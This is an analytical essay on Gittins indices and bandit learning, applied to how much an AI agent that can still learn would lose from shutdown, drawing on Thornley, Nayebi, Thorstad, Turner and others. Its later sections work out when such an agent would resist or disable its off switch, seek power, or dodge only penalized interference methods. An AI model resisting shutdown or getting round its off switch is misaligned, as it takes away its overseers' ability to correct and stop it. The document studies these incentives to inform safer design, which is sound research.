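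A lump sum also makes the index easier to calculate. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, use a method in which the agent never retires but can return the option to its starting state at any time, forgetting all results so far. The most the agent can expect to earn this way is G / (1 − γ). Restarting is worth as much as the fresh option, so the agent restarts exactly when it would otherwise retire.

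Suppose, for example, that the doctor restarts if the first patient fails to recover, and otherwise continues for ever. The value V of this plan satisfies V = 0.5 + ½ × 6 + ½ × 0.9 × V, where 6 is the discounted value of the later rounds after a success. This gives V = 3.5 / 0.55, or about 6.36. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.636, which matches the third row of the table. Katehakis and Derman's procedure instead compares continuing with restarting after every possible run of results up to some large number of patients. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value, and increases that number until the bounds are close. They report 7.028 for the fresh treatment at γ = 0.9, in agreement with Weber.

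### Why the index is higher than the average

An option's index is never below its expected payoff in the next round, because the agent can always try it once and quit. The index exceeds that payoff when some results would lead the agent to quit and others to stay. The agent can then quit after bad results, losing only the rounds it has already spent, and act on good results for the rest of its time.

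For the new treatment, the gap between average and index is large. The indices below are from Weber's table for γ = 0.9 and from Villar and colleagues' for γ = 0.99:

| Results so far | Chance that the next patient recovers | Index at γ = 0.9 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two failures | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
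| Three failures | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

At γ = 0.9, the doctor should try the new treatment unless the old one works for more than about 70 per cent of patients. At γ = 0.99, the threshold rises to 87 per cent because the doctor has longer to use what they learn from the trial. The index falls after each failure but stays above the average. If the old treatment works 60 per cent of the time, the doctor gives up on the new one after one early failure at γ = 0.9 and after two at γ = 0.99.

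Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, define the "learning component" as the difference between the index and the expected immediate reward. They prove that, of two options with the same expected reward, the one with the more uncertain reward rate has the larger learning component. Their proof covers success-or-failure options and options with normally distributed payoffs, among others. For normal payoffs, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that the index never falls as the variance of the agent's prior belief rises.

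The published tables show how quickly evidence shrinks this component. A treatment with as many successes as failures always has an average of 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 its index is 0.703 with no results, 0.635 after one success and one failure, and 0.601 after two of each. After nine of each it is 0.537, and after 99 of each it is 0.504. By then the doctor knows the rate so well that she would learn very little from another patient.

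A less-tested option can therefore be the better choice even when it is less likely to succeed. In an example of Weber's, one drug has had one success and two failures, and another has had five successes and six failures. The first drug has the lower chance of working on the next patient (0.40 against 0.46), but at γ = 0.9 it has the higher index (0.5163 against 0.5156), so the doctor should use it next.

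The agent seeks information only when it expects the later benefit to outweigh what it gives up to learn, so it may stop learning while it is still wrong. The doctor, for example, drops the new treatment after a single failure because the old one works for 60 per cent of patients. The doctor knows there is still a 16 per cent chance that the new treatment is better, but will never find out, because using the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one. Villar and colleagues contrast the index rule with rules designed to minimize average losses in the very long run, which must keep trying every treatment however poor it looks. In their simulations, bandit methods gave more patients the better treatment but often left too little evidence to establish statistically that it was better. They reported that nobody had yet used the bandit solution in an actual clinical trial.

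### Choosing among several uncertain options

An agent with several uncertain options has to decide which to try first, how long to persist with it, and when to come back to it. The index theorem gives one rule for all these decisions, which is to calculate each option's index separately and always continue with the option with the highest index. Under the theorem's conditions, this rule maximizes expected discounted reward.

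The Gittins index greatly reduces the computation needed. The standard method works backwards through every combination of results that the options could produce. By Villar and colleagues' formulas, three treatments and a horizon of 100 patients require about 1.1 billion calculations with the standard method and 4,851 with the index. The index's number doesn't grow with the number of treatments, since all of them can use the same table.

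Scully and Terenin use a puzzle about boxes to show what the index takes into account. An agent has one open box with a prize of 10. It can open two others at a cost of 1 each, and keeps one prize at the end. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, A would be better, with an expected result of 11 against 10.6. But it may open both. A box's index here is the prize in hand that would make opening it just break even. For A, solving ½ × (14 − G) = 1 gives an index G of 12. For B, solving ⅕ × (18 − G) = 1 gives 13. So the agent should open B first, and open A only if B is empty. That plan has an expected result of 11.4, while starting with A gives 11.3. The puzzle has no discounting, but the theorem still holds because the choosing is certain to end.

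Kleinberg gives another reason to believe the theorem, based on the principle that adding an option should never change which of the others is best. Suppose one option has the highest index, and we add a sure payoff between that index and the next highest. The option with the highest index must now be the best choice, because it beats the sure payoff and the sure payoff beats every other option. By the principle, that option was also the best choice before we added the sure payoff. The principle sounds much more obvious than the theorem, but Kleinberg remarks that nobody knows how to prove it directly.

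### Weber's proof

Researchers have proved the index theorem in more than twenty ways. The shortest proof to explain is Weber's (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, in which an imaginary gambler pays a charge for every round of play. An option's index is the highest charge the gambler would accept for it, given the right to quit after any round. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) likewise describes the index as a threshold price for further play.

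If bad results lower the option's index below the charge, the gambler would rather quit. Suppose the casino then lowers the charge to the new index, so that playing on is again just worthwhile, but never raises it when results improve. Weber calls this the prevailing charge. It equals the lowest index the option has had so far.

The casino has set each option's charges so that the gambler can expect at best to break even on it. He could expect an overall profit only if he could expect one on at least one option, so under any policy his expected discounted rewards are no greater than the expected discounted charges he pays.

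The next step is to find the policy under which he pays the most. An option's charge never rises as he plays it. Weber's example has one option with successive charges of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another with 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Discounting gives the earliest payments the most weight, so the total is greatest if he pays the largest charges first, in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7 and so on. He does this by always playing the option with the highest prevailing charge, which is the index rule.

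He also breaks even exactly under the index rule. He would lose money only if he left an option while its index was above its prevailing charge, because he would have paid for the early rounds and missed the profitable ones. The index rule never has him do this, so his rewards equal the charges he pays. Those charges are the largest any policy could produce, and no policy's rewards can exceed its charges, so no policy earns more than the index rule.

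*Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) adapts Weber's proof to a robust version of the index, for decision-makers who are unsure of the probabilities themselves. The paper uses Weber's proof because it relies less than the other proofs on the ordinary rules for averaging.

### What the theorem needs

The proof also helps explain the theorem's conditions. The agent must work on one option at a time because the argument arranges all the charges in a single sequence. Options it leaves alone must not change, or a charge could rise or fall while the gambler was playing elsewhere. The options must also be independent, so that the gambler learns nothing about one by playing another. Hirling and colleagues study two coins that violate this condition because whatever the gambler learns about one is equally informative about the other. Testing the second coin to learn about it then has no special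 value.

The last condition is geometric discounting, with the same γ in every round and no end date. If the gambler puts off playing an option by three rounds, all its rewards and charges shrink by the same factor of γ³, so a charge that is fair today is still fair then. This no longer holds with a fixed end date, because an option's value then depends on how many rounds remain, and that number falls whether or not the agent uses the option. Suppose option A gives 6 the first time the agent uses it and nothing afterwards, while B gives nothing the first time, 11 the second time and nothing afterwards. A has the higher index, because B's average over two rounds is at most 5.5. With γ = 0.9 and no end date, starting with A is better, 14.91 against 14.76. But if there are only two rounds and the agent doesn't discount, starting with A yields 6 and using B twice yields 11.

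Scully and Terenin warn that small changes to the problem can break the theorem. For example, if the agent in their puzzle may take a box without first opening it, choosing by the index is no longer certain to be best. Choosing by the index often remains a good approximation, though, and they consider comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent sure one a useful principle even where the theorem fails.

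Comparing one uncertain activity with one fixed alternative requires much less than the full theorem, because there is no other uncertain option that the activity could depend on or that the agent would leave waiting. The argument from R − λT is enough if the agent discounts geometrically, can quit at any time, and gets the same sure payoff forever after quitting.

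## What shutdown costs an agent that can still learn

If we treat permanent shutdown as retirement from a bandit problem, the lump sum is the shutdown value W, which is how much value the agent expects the world to have, by its own goal, after it is turned off. Receiving W now is worth the same as receiving a certain (1 − γ)W every round, so the agent prefers to continue exactly when the Gittins index of its activity is above (1 − γ)W.

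*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) shows when such an agent would choose to stop. A walker comes repeatedly to a patch of grass that may hide a snake. Crossing is quicker than taking the detour, and only crossing shows whether a snake is there this time. De Lara proves that the best plan switches at most once, from crossing to avoiding, and only after an encounter with a snake. An agent following this plan would quit only just after a bad result. If people told it to stop at any other time, and the command carried no information about the activity, it would prefer to go on.

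### The value of staying on

Nayebi's result about agents that earn nothing once they are off covers a much wider class of problems. Such an agent does not shut down if any other action has a positive Q*, the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Nayebi treats the agent's beliefs as the state of the problem, so Q* includes the reward the agent expects from using what it will learn. Q* can therefore be positive even if every alternative to shutdown has a negative expected payoff in the next round.

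### An activity that is either good or bad

A small example separates the value of learning from the rest. An agent's activity is good with probability p, in which case it gains G in every round, or bad, in which case it loses L in every round. One round of acting shows which. Being off is worth 0, and so is sitting idle. If the activity turns out to be good, the agent carries on for ever and collects G / (1 − γ). If it turns out to be bad, the agent loses L once and quits. Continuing is therefore worth

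pG / (1 − γ) − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when

p / (1 − p) > (1 − γ)L / G.

The left side of the condition is the odds that the activity is good. An agent that looked only at the next round would need odds above L / G. At γ = 0.9, the chance to learn cuts the required odds to a tenth of L / G.

If G and L are both 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent with p = 0.3 expects to lose 0.4 in the next round. But continuing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 = 2.3, so the agent loses 2.3 if it is shut down, and it would give up anything less than that to stay on. Its index is 2.3 divided by the discounted time it expects to spend on the activity, which is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, giving about 0.62. The agent would therefore prefer a trial even if being off were worth a sure 0.6 a round, because it could still take that payoff after a bad first round. When being off is worth 0, the agent prefers shutdown only if p is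 below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

| Probability that the activity is good | Expected payoff of the next round | Value of continuing | Learning premium | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.90 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.31 |
| 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 2.30 | 2.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 7.80 | 1.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

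The learning premium is the value that continuing has only because the agent can later use what it learns. At p = 0.3, an agent that could not learn would expect to lose 0.4 in the next round and would then do best to quit. Continuing is worth 2.3 to an agent that can learn, so the premium is 2.7. At p = 0.8, even an agent that could not learn would continue, and would expect 0.6 a round, or 6 in all. Learning adds only 1.8, by letting the agent quit if the activity is bad.

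A confident agent that is shut down loses mostly the good it already expects to do. Lowering its confidence from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the total loss, although it raises the learning premium. The agent with confidence 0.3 loses only the value of future learning.

In general, the premium is γ / (1 − γ) times the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L. That smaller amount is also the robot's incentive to defer to a rational human in the off-switch game. The human's answer in that game improves one decision, whereas a trial improves every decision after the first, and at γ = 0.9 those later rounds have a combined weight of 9. Doubt that gives an agent a reason to ask about a single action therefore gives it a larger reason to stay on when the activity continues. Asking would still be better than a trial if a human who knew the answer could give it at once, because the agent would avoid the bad first round.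 Asking would then be worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

### How quickly results reveal the truth

One round rarely settles such a question. Suppose instead that each round reveals the truth with probability q and otherwise shows nothing. Let V be the value of continuing until the truth comes out. After an uninformative round the agent is back where it started, so

V = pG − (1 − p)L + γ[q × pG / (1 − γ) + (1 − q)V].

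V is positive, and the agent prefers to continue, when the odds that the activity is good exceed

(L / G) × (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γq).

With G = L = 1 and γ = 0.9, slower learning has these effects:

| Chance that a round reveals the truth (q) | Lowest p at which the agent continues | Value of continuing at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | −0.7 |
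| 0 | 0.50 | −4.0 |

An agent with p = 0.3 continues only if q is above about 0.15, which means it expects to wait fewer than about seven rounds for the answer.

The economists Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) derive the same threshold for a different purpose in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*. A player chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one that costs c each time. If the risky option is good, it pays off with probability λ, for an average gain of g after costs. Their cutoff for a single player is the formula above, with c in place of L, g in place of G and λ in place of q.

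In their model, a success proves that the option is good, while a failure only makes the player more pessimistic. With c = g = 1, λ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the player quits once p falls below 0.15. A player who starts at p = 0.3 drops to 0.18 after one failure and 0.10 after two, and so quits after the second. A good option fails twice in a row a quarter of the time, so some players abandon a good option without ever learning that it is good.

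In *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) let good and bad news arrive at different speeds and find that the confidence an agent needs to continue depends only on the faster speed. An assistant that hears about complaints quickly and successes slowly would need the same confidence if those speeds were swapped.

Lizzeri and colleagues also ask what changes if an agent can learn about a project without working on it. Suppose a safe project pays 10, an uncertain one pays 15 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, news arrives at a rate of 5, and the discount rate is 1. By their formula, an agent that can learn only by doing should take the uncertain project if it is at least 25 per cent sure the project is good. If it can learn just as fast without working on the project, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, the same as for an agent that ignores learning.

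An agent that can learn from outside information no longer needs to act in order to learn, but it still has a reason to stay on. Suppose the agent in the two-state example can sit idle for one round and find out from another clinic's figures whether its activity is good. Staying on is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7, compared with 2.3 from a trial, because the agent no longer risks a bad first round. It would prefer to stop sending the messages for now, but it would lose more from being shut down than if it could learn only by trial.

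When q = 0, the learning premium disappears, and the agent continues only if the activity looks good on present evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that much AI research assumes this case. An agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. A robot that bypasses the human in the off-switch game behaves the same way, because the human is its only source of further information.

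The size of q depends partly on what the agent is unsure about. An agent can often settle doubts about facts by acting, but acting does much less to settle doubts about what people value, unless people react to what it does. For example, attendance figures show how many patients came, but not whether the manager would accept ten offended patients in exchange for ten more kept appointments. The learning argument for staying on is therefore strongest for an agent that takes its goal as given and doubts only its methods. Even then, results may come late. Lizzeri and colleagues assume that payoffs stay hidden throughout, which they consider a reasonable approximation for some public policies and for retirement savings.

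### Trials that do lasting harm

The agent in the example can risk a trial because it loses only L if the trial goes badly. With p = 0.3 and G = 1, continuing is worth 3 − 0.7L, so the agent prefers shutdown if L is more than about 4.3. If L is 100, the agent must be 91 per cent sure that the activity is good before it prefers a trial, and if L is 1,000, it must be 99 per cent sure.

The required odds also depend on whether the harm ends when the agent quits. Suppose a bad trial causes a loss of L in that round and in every later one, whatever the agent does next. The required odds then go back to L / G, as if the agent learned nothing, because it learns the truth too late to use it. De Lara's walker can learn by crossing the grass only because the snake's bite is painful but not lethal.

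Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption. They study agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. To meet the guarantee, an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, such an agent is certain either to perish or to become incapacitated, their term for losing every means of perishing.

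An agent that follows the Gittins index does not have to meet such a guarantee, and it would turn down a trial it knew was too dangerous. It is still at risk if its beliefs do not account for the danger. If the agent in the example believes L is 1 when it is actually 100, it will choose a trial that it values at 2.3 but that is worth −67.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Leaving exploration to the mentor avoids reckless trials, and in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. But the probability that Mentee hands over control falls to zero as it learns.

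### What the world is worth without the agent

Setting the value of being off at zero is a substantial assumption. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any computable environment. In their model, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. They prove that a version of AIXI that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards range from 0 to 1, and seeks it if they range from −1 to 0. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally wouldn't change what an agent does, but it does here because the reward for being dead stays at zero.

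In the two-state example, too, subtracting 0.7 from every payoff the agent gets while it is on lowers its index from 0.62 to −0.08, so it prefers to be off. A designer who compares the index with a shutdown value must therefore measure both on the same scale.

An agent that cares about patients, no matter who helps them, must also count what people would do without it. Suppose the manager would run the same trial one round after switching the agent off. Being off is then worth 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07, so shutdown loses only 0.23, because of the delay. If people already know whether the activity is good, and would take it up in the next round if it is, being off is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7, and the agent prefers that to running a trial worth 2.3.

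In these cases the agent has to compare the two totals directly, because the index is for comparing an activity with a fixed payoff, and what people achieve after the shutdown depends on whether the activity is good. An agent stands to lose much from shutdown mainly if it believes nobody else would run the trial, or if it gives no weight to good done by others.

### One switch for several activities

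The clinic's assistant may also book appointments and answer questions, and a single switch may stop all of these activities at once. When activities are independent and run at the same time, the losses from stopping them add up. With ten activities like the one in the example, the total loss from shutdown would be 23.

If the agent can work on only one activity at a time, the index theorem applies. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) covers several projects with one reward for leaving them all. An investigator should take that reward once it is higher than every project's index. Adding a second activity just like the first raises the cost of shutdown from 2.3 to about 3.7, because the agent can turn to the second if the first is bad. The agent still prefers shutdown only when p is below 9 per cent for both.

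When one switch stops several activities, an agent can also have a reason to avoid a shutdown aimed at an activity it would stop anyway. At p = 0.05, the assistant would stop sending the new messages without being told. But if the same switch also ends a booking service that is certainly worth 1 a round, the assistant loses 10 − 0 = 10 by being shut down. If the messages had a separate switch, it would lose nothing by complying.

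### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five separate objectives instead of a single reward. In order of priority, they are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are set far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. What the agent could learn about its task counts only towards the last objective. Nayebi proves that this works for a single round if the task's payoff has a known limit.

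The proof is harder over many rounds because the agent also earns credit for deferring later. It might gain by failing to defer once if that lets it defer more often afterwards. Nayebi rules this out by making the loss from one failure larger than any possible gain from all later rounds combined. Raising the weight on deference can achieve this only if γ is below 1/2, so that all later rounds together count for less than the present one. For higher values of γ, Nayebi also has to cap the rewards. The proof covers the worst case, so it does not show that ranked objectives would fail without the cap.

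At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.3, however, continuing is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.1 to the agent in the two-state example, so it prefers shutdown and has no reason to resist it.

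## How the length of the future changes the answer

Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 is thus enough to make the two-state agent prefer shutdown at p = 0.3. When G and L are equal, it prefers to continue if

p > (1 − γ) / (2 − γ).

A fixed horizon has a similar effect. If the agent has n rounds left and does not discount, a good activity earns nG in total and a bad one still loses L only once. Continuing is then worth npG − (1 − p)L, which for equal G and L is positive when p is above 1 / (n + 1). This is the same condition with n in place of 1 / (1 − γ), the total weight of all rounds under discounting. So a γ of 0.9 has the same effect here as ten undiscounted rounds. With G = L = 1:

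| Undiscounted rounds | Equivalent γ | Lowest p at which the agent continues | Value of continuing at p = 0.3 | Gittins index at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 29.3 | 0.95 |

At p = 0.3, the agent accepts shutdown with two rounds left but not with three. At γ = 0, the index equals the expected payoff of the next round, because payoffs from later rounds count for nothing.

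For any activity, the index never falls as γ rises. A patient agent with discount factor γ′ can copy the best stopping rule of an impatient agent with a lower factor γ, and also quit at random after each round with probability 1 − γ/γ′. Its payoff in round t then has an expected weight of γ′^t × (γ/γ′)^t = γ^t, so it gets the same ratio of reward to time as the impatient agent. Its index is therefore at least as high.

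### Deadlines and uneven discounting

For an agent with a fixed end date, the confidence it needs to justify avoiding shutdown rises with each round. If it has not yet run its trial, it may have a reason to avoid shutdown in January but not in June, even though it has learned nothing in between.

The doctor in the earlier example could face the same kind of deadline. Without discounting, the new treatment is worth trying with four patients left but not with three. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin (1956) showed in *On Sequential Designs for Maximizing the Sum of n Observations* that, for this problem, some best plan never returns to the uncertain option after leaving it for the known one. If a plan used the known treatment before the new one, the doctor could move those rounds to the end without changing their payoff, and would learn about the new treatment sooner.

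This argument can fail when the weights of the rounds fall unevenly. The general condition, given in Berry and Fristedt's *Bandit Problems* (1985), is that the share of the remaining weight beyond the current round never increases. With a fixed end date this share falls to zero, and with geometric discounting it stays at γ.

An agent biased towards the present violates the condition. Suppose it discounts at γ = 0.9 and also gives every round after the current one a tenth of its usual weight. At p = 0.3, a trial now is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.9) − 0.7 = −0.13, while a trial that starts next round is worth 0.09 × 2.3, or about 0.21. So the agent puts the trial off every round and never learns anything, yet in each round it would give up as much as 0.21 to avoid being switched off. If it foresaw its own delays, it would see that it gains nothing by staying on.

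Suppose instead that an agent discounts geometrically, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.3, but faces a 10 per cent chance of permanent shutdown after every round. This lowers its effective discount factor to 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so it loses only about 2.1 if someone switches it off now. Without that risk, continuing would be worth 29.3. The agent would therefore give up as much as 27 to remove the risk, about thirteen times what it would give up to avoid one immediate shutdown. The risk of later shutdown reduces what the agent loses by being switched off now, but leaves it with a strong reason to disable the switch.

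### Learners who stop too soon

A long future doesn't always favour going on. An agent following the best plan may still give up on something good, like the doctor who drops the new treatment after one failure. Economists call this incomplete learning. In Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), a shop that does not know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices may settle on the worse price for ever. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) traces the same outcome to discounting in a general class of bandit problems, where the Gittins index gives the best plan.

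How often this happens depends on γ. In Renault and colleagues' model, with the same payoffs and success rate as before, a player who starts at p = 0.3 behaves as follows:

| Discount factor | Failures in a row before the player quits | Chance of abandoning a good option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 3% |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.4% |

A more patient player is less likely to quit a good option, but in this model the mistake remains possible at any discount factor below 1. Once the player has quit, it loses nothing by being shut down, unless it might still hear about the option from somebody else. People who knew the option was good would have to persuade the player to start again.

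Some discounting learners end up differently. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show that under general conditions such an agent's beliefs settle in the long run, though not always on the truth. In some of their cases, the agent does best by learning the whole truth.

In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (1989), Easley and Kiefer add that an agent can always learn everything its data could reveal while giving up as little value as it likes. Other policies that are almost as good may lead to very different beliefs. The loss can be so small partly because the agent can delay its experiments. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 1 in round 100 counts for less than 0.00003 today, so the agent gives up almost nothing by planning late experiments. Those experiments are also worth very little to it today, so it may plan to go on learning forever and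 still lose almost nothing if people switch it off.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems about agents that could interfere with their own shutdown button. They rest on these premises:

| Premise | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | It ranks two prospects the same way whatever else is on offer | 1, 2, 3 |
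| Transitivity | If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and uses the prediction to value its present options | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it likes better | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care how probability is divided between prospects it values equally | 1 |
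| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself | 1 |
| Completeness | It can rank any two prospects, if only as exactly equal | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between two lives with the same payoff in every round and the same end date | 3 |
| Patience | It gives up some payoff now for enough later, and turns down some payoff now that costs it too much later | 3 |

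In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and that one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. For example, at p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the two-state agent values staying on at 2.3 and being off at 0. If people will press the button with probability 0.5, leaving it alone has an expected value of 1.15. Lowering that probability to 0.1 raises the expected value to 2.07.

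The second theorem concerns how often an agent has no preference about the button. If a complete ranking ranks two prospects equally, any improvement to one of them breaks the tie. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and could have a short or a long life, with between zero and five discoveries in each. This gives 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent always prefers more discoveries within a life of a given length, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of those pairs.

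The two-state agent seems to be an exception only because sitting idle and being off are both worth exactly zero, which makes it indifferent to shutdown whenever p is too low for a trial. If there were a small chance that another clinic would send it useful figures, it would prefer to stay on.

The third theorem covers cases where interfering with a button takes time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goal. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second round than 50 in the first, and doesn't care whether it spends a round discovering nothing or shuts down before that round. It must then prefer discovering nothing in the first round and 101 facts in the second to discovering 50 facts in the first and then shutting down, so it would give up 50 discoveries to stay on for one more round.

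Thornley's general proof concerns an agent that compares continuing with shutting down at some later round. If it prefers to continue, it will accept an earlier loss for a large enough gain after that round. If it prefers to shut down, it will give up an earlier gain to avoid a bad enough continuation. An indifferent agent will do both. The more patient the agent, the larger the early sacrifice it will make. Patience also makes an agent useful, so designers face a trade-off between usefulness and willingness to be shut down.

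In the two-state example, suppose the agent is idle and will be shut down before the next round unless it gives up some reward now. With p = 0.3, it would give up nothing at γ = 0.5, up to 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07 at γ = 0.9, and up to about 29 at γ = 0.99.

Thornley considers building impatient agents promising, as long as people can make interference require a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. Impatience works best on agents that doubt their activity is good. At γ = 0.5, the two-state agent accepts shutdown if p is below one third, but an agent certain that its activity is good still values staying on at 2.

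The length of a round also matters. Thornley points out that each action starts a new round. An agent that acts once a second with a γ of 0.5 gives almost no weight to anything a minute away.

### Does the trade-off apply after a request?

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. In Thorstad's version of the model, a human may first request shutdown, and the agent updates its beliefs before it decides what to do about the button. The request could be evidence that continuing risks a catastrophe. An agent that interpreted it that way might help cause its own shutdown while satisfying all six of Thornley's premises.

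After a request, an agent that cares about what people want would also stop being indifferent between interfering with the button and leaving it alone, because one choice defies the person who asked. This would violate one of the premises.

Both replies identify real gaps in the argument from the theorem to a prediction about AI systems, but the first is weaker when the agent is patient. At p = 0.3, the two-state agent's odds that its activity is good are 3 to 7. To make it prefer shutdown, a request must cut those odds by a factor of more than 4.3 at γ = 0.9, and by more than 43 at γ = 0.99. The second reply doesn't depend on patience in this way, but the agent's respect for requests must still outweigh what it expects to gain by continuing. Thornley doubts that training could guarantee this. An agent trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only the particular methods its designers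 had penalized.

Other researchers connect long horizons with avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an environment from Alexander Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. The agent has further choices in either room but none once it shuts down. Turner and colleagues argue that agents that maximize their long-run average reward would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

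Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what an agent might do in a situation not seen in training. They start with learned rewards that make shutdown the best choice there, then swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can revisit. The agent collects the reward for being off only once but can collect the other repeatedly, so it now prefers not to shut down if γ is high enough. So for every set of rewards that favours shutdown, there is at least one that favours avoiding it.

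Krakovna and Kramar turn this into a probability by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any rewards that fit its training. Thorstad rejects that assumption. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. The objection seems right, and it makes the result weak evidence about how often trained systems would resist shutdown. The objection doesn't affect the thresholds in the two-state example, where the agent's goal is fixed and only its beliefs and patience vary.

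### Preferences only between lives of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes to avoid the second and third theorems by dropping Completeness. The agent would have preferences only between lives that last the same number of rounds before shutdown. It would have no preference between a shorter life and a longer one, however good or bad either was. Thornley defines having no preference by behaviour, as picking at random between the two options. People do something similar when they choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

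In practice, an agent's actions affect how long it is likely to survive. Thornley imagines an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make the two. Resisting yields more on average, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2. But for a given length of life, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, with one against none if the life is short and three against two if it is long.

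Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it doesn't prefer one to the other, just as nobody would bribe an ice-cream seller to rig a draw between flavours they like equally. So the paperclip agent allows shutdown.

Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent adds up an action's expected utility for each possible length of its future and ignores how likely the action makes each length. It behaves like someone who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any moment, but who might still save for old age.

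In the two-state example, let p = 0.3 and G = L = 1, with no discounting. The agent will run for either one round or four. If it allows shutdown, it has a 10 per cent chance of running for all four. Resisting lowers its first-round payoff by 0.2 but raises that chance to 90 per cent.

| Plan | Value if life lasts one round | Value if life lasts four rounds | Sum over lengths | Ordinary expected utility |
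|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the trial and allow shutdown | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.31 |
| Stay idle and allow shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the trial and resist | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.21 |
| Stay idle and resist | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.20 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer resists and runs the trial. Thornley's agent, which ranks plans by the sum over lengths, runs the trial without resisting. It values what it could learn within a four-round life, but it won't give anything up to make that life more likely.

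The agent also runs a trial whose result it will probably have no time to use, with an expected loss of 0.31. Designers can set the relative scales of the utilities so that the agent acts as if four-round lives were rarer. If it treats their probability as below about 44 per cent, it stays idle. But it would then stay idle even when people meant to let it run.

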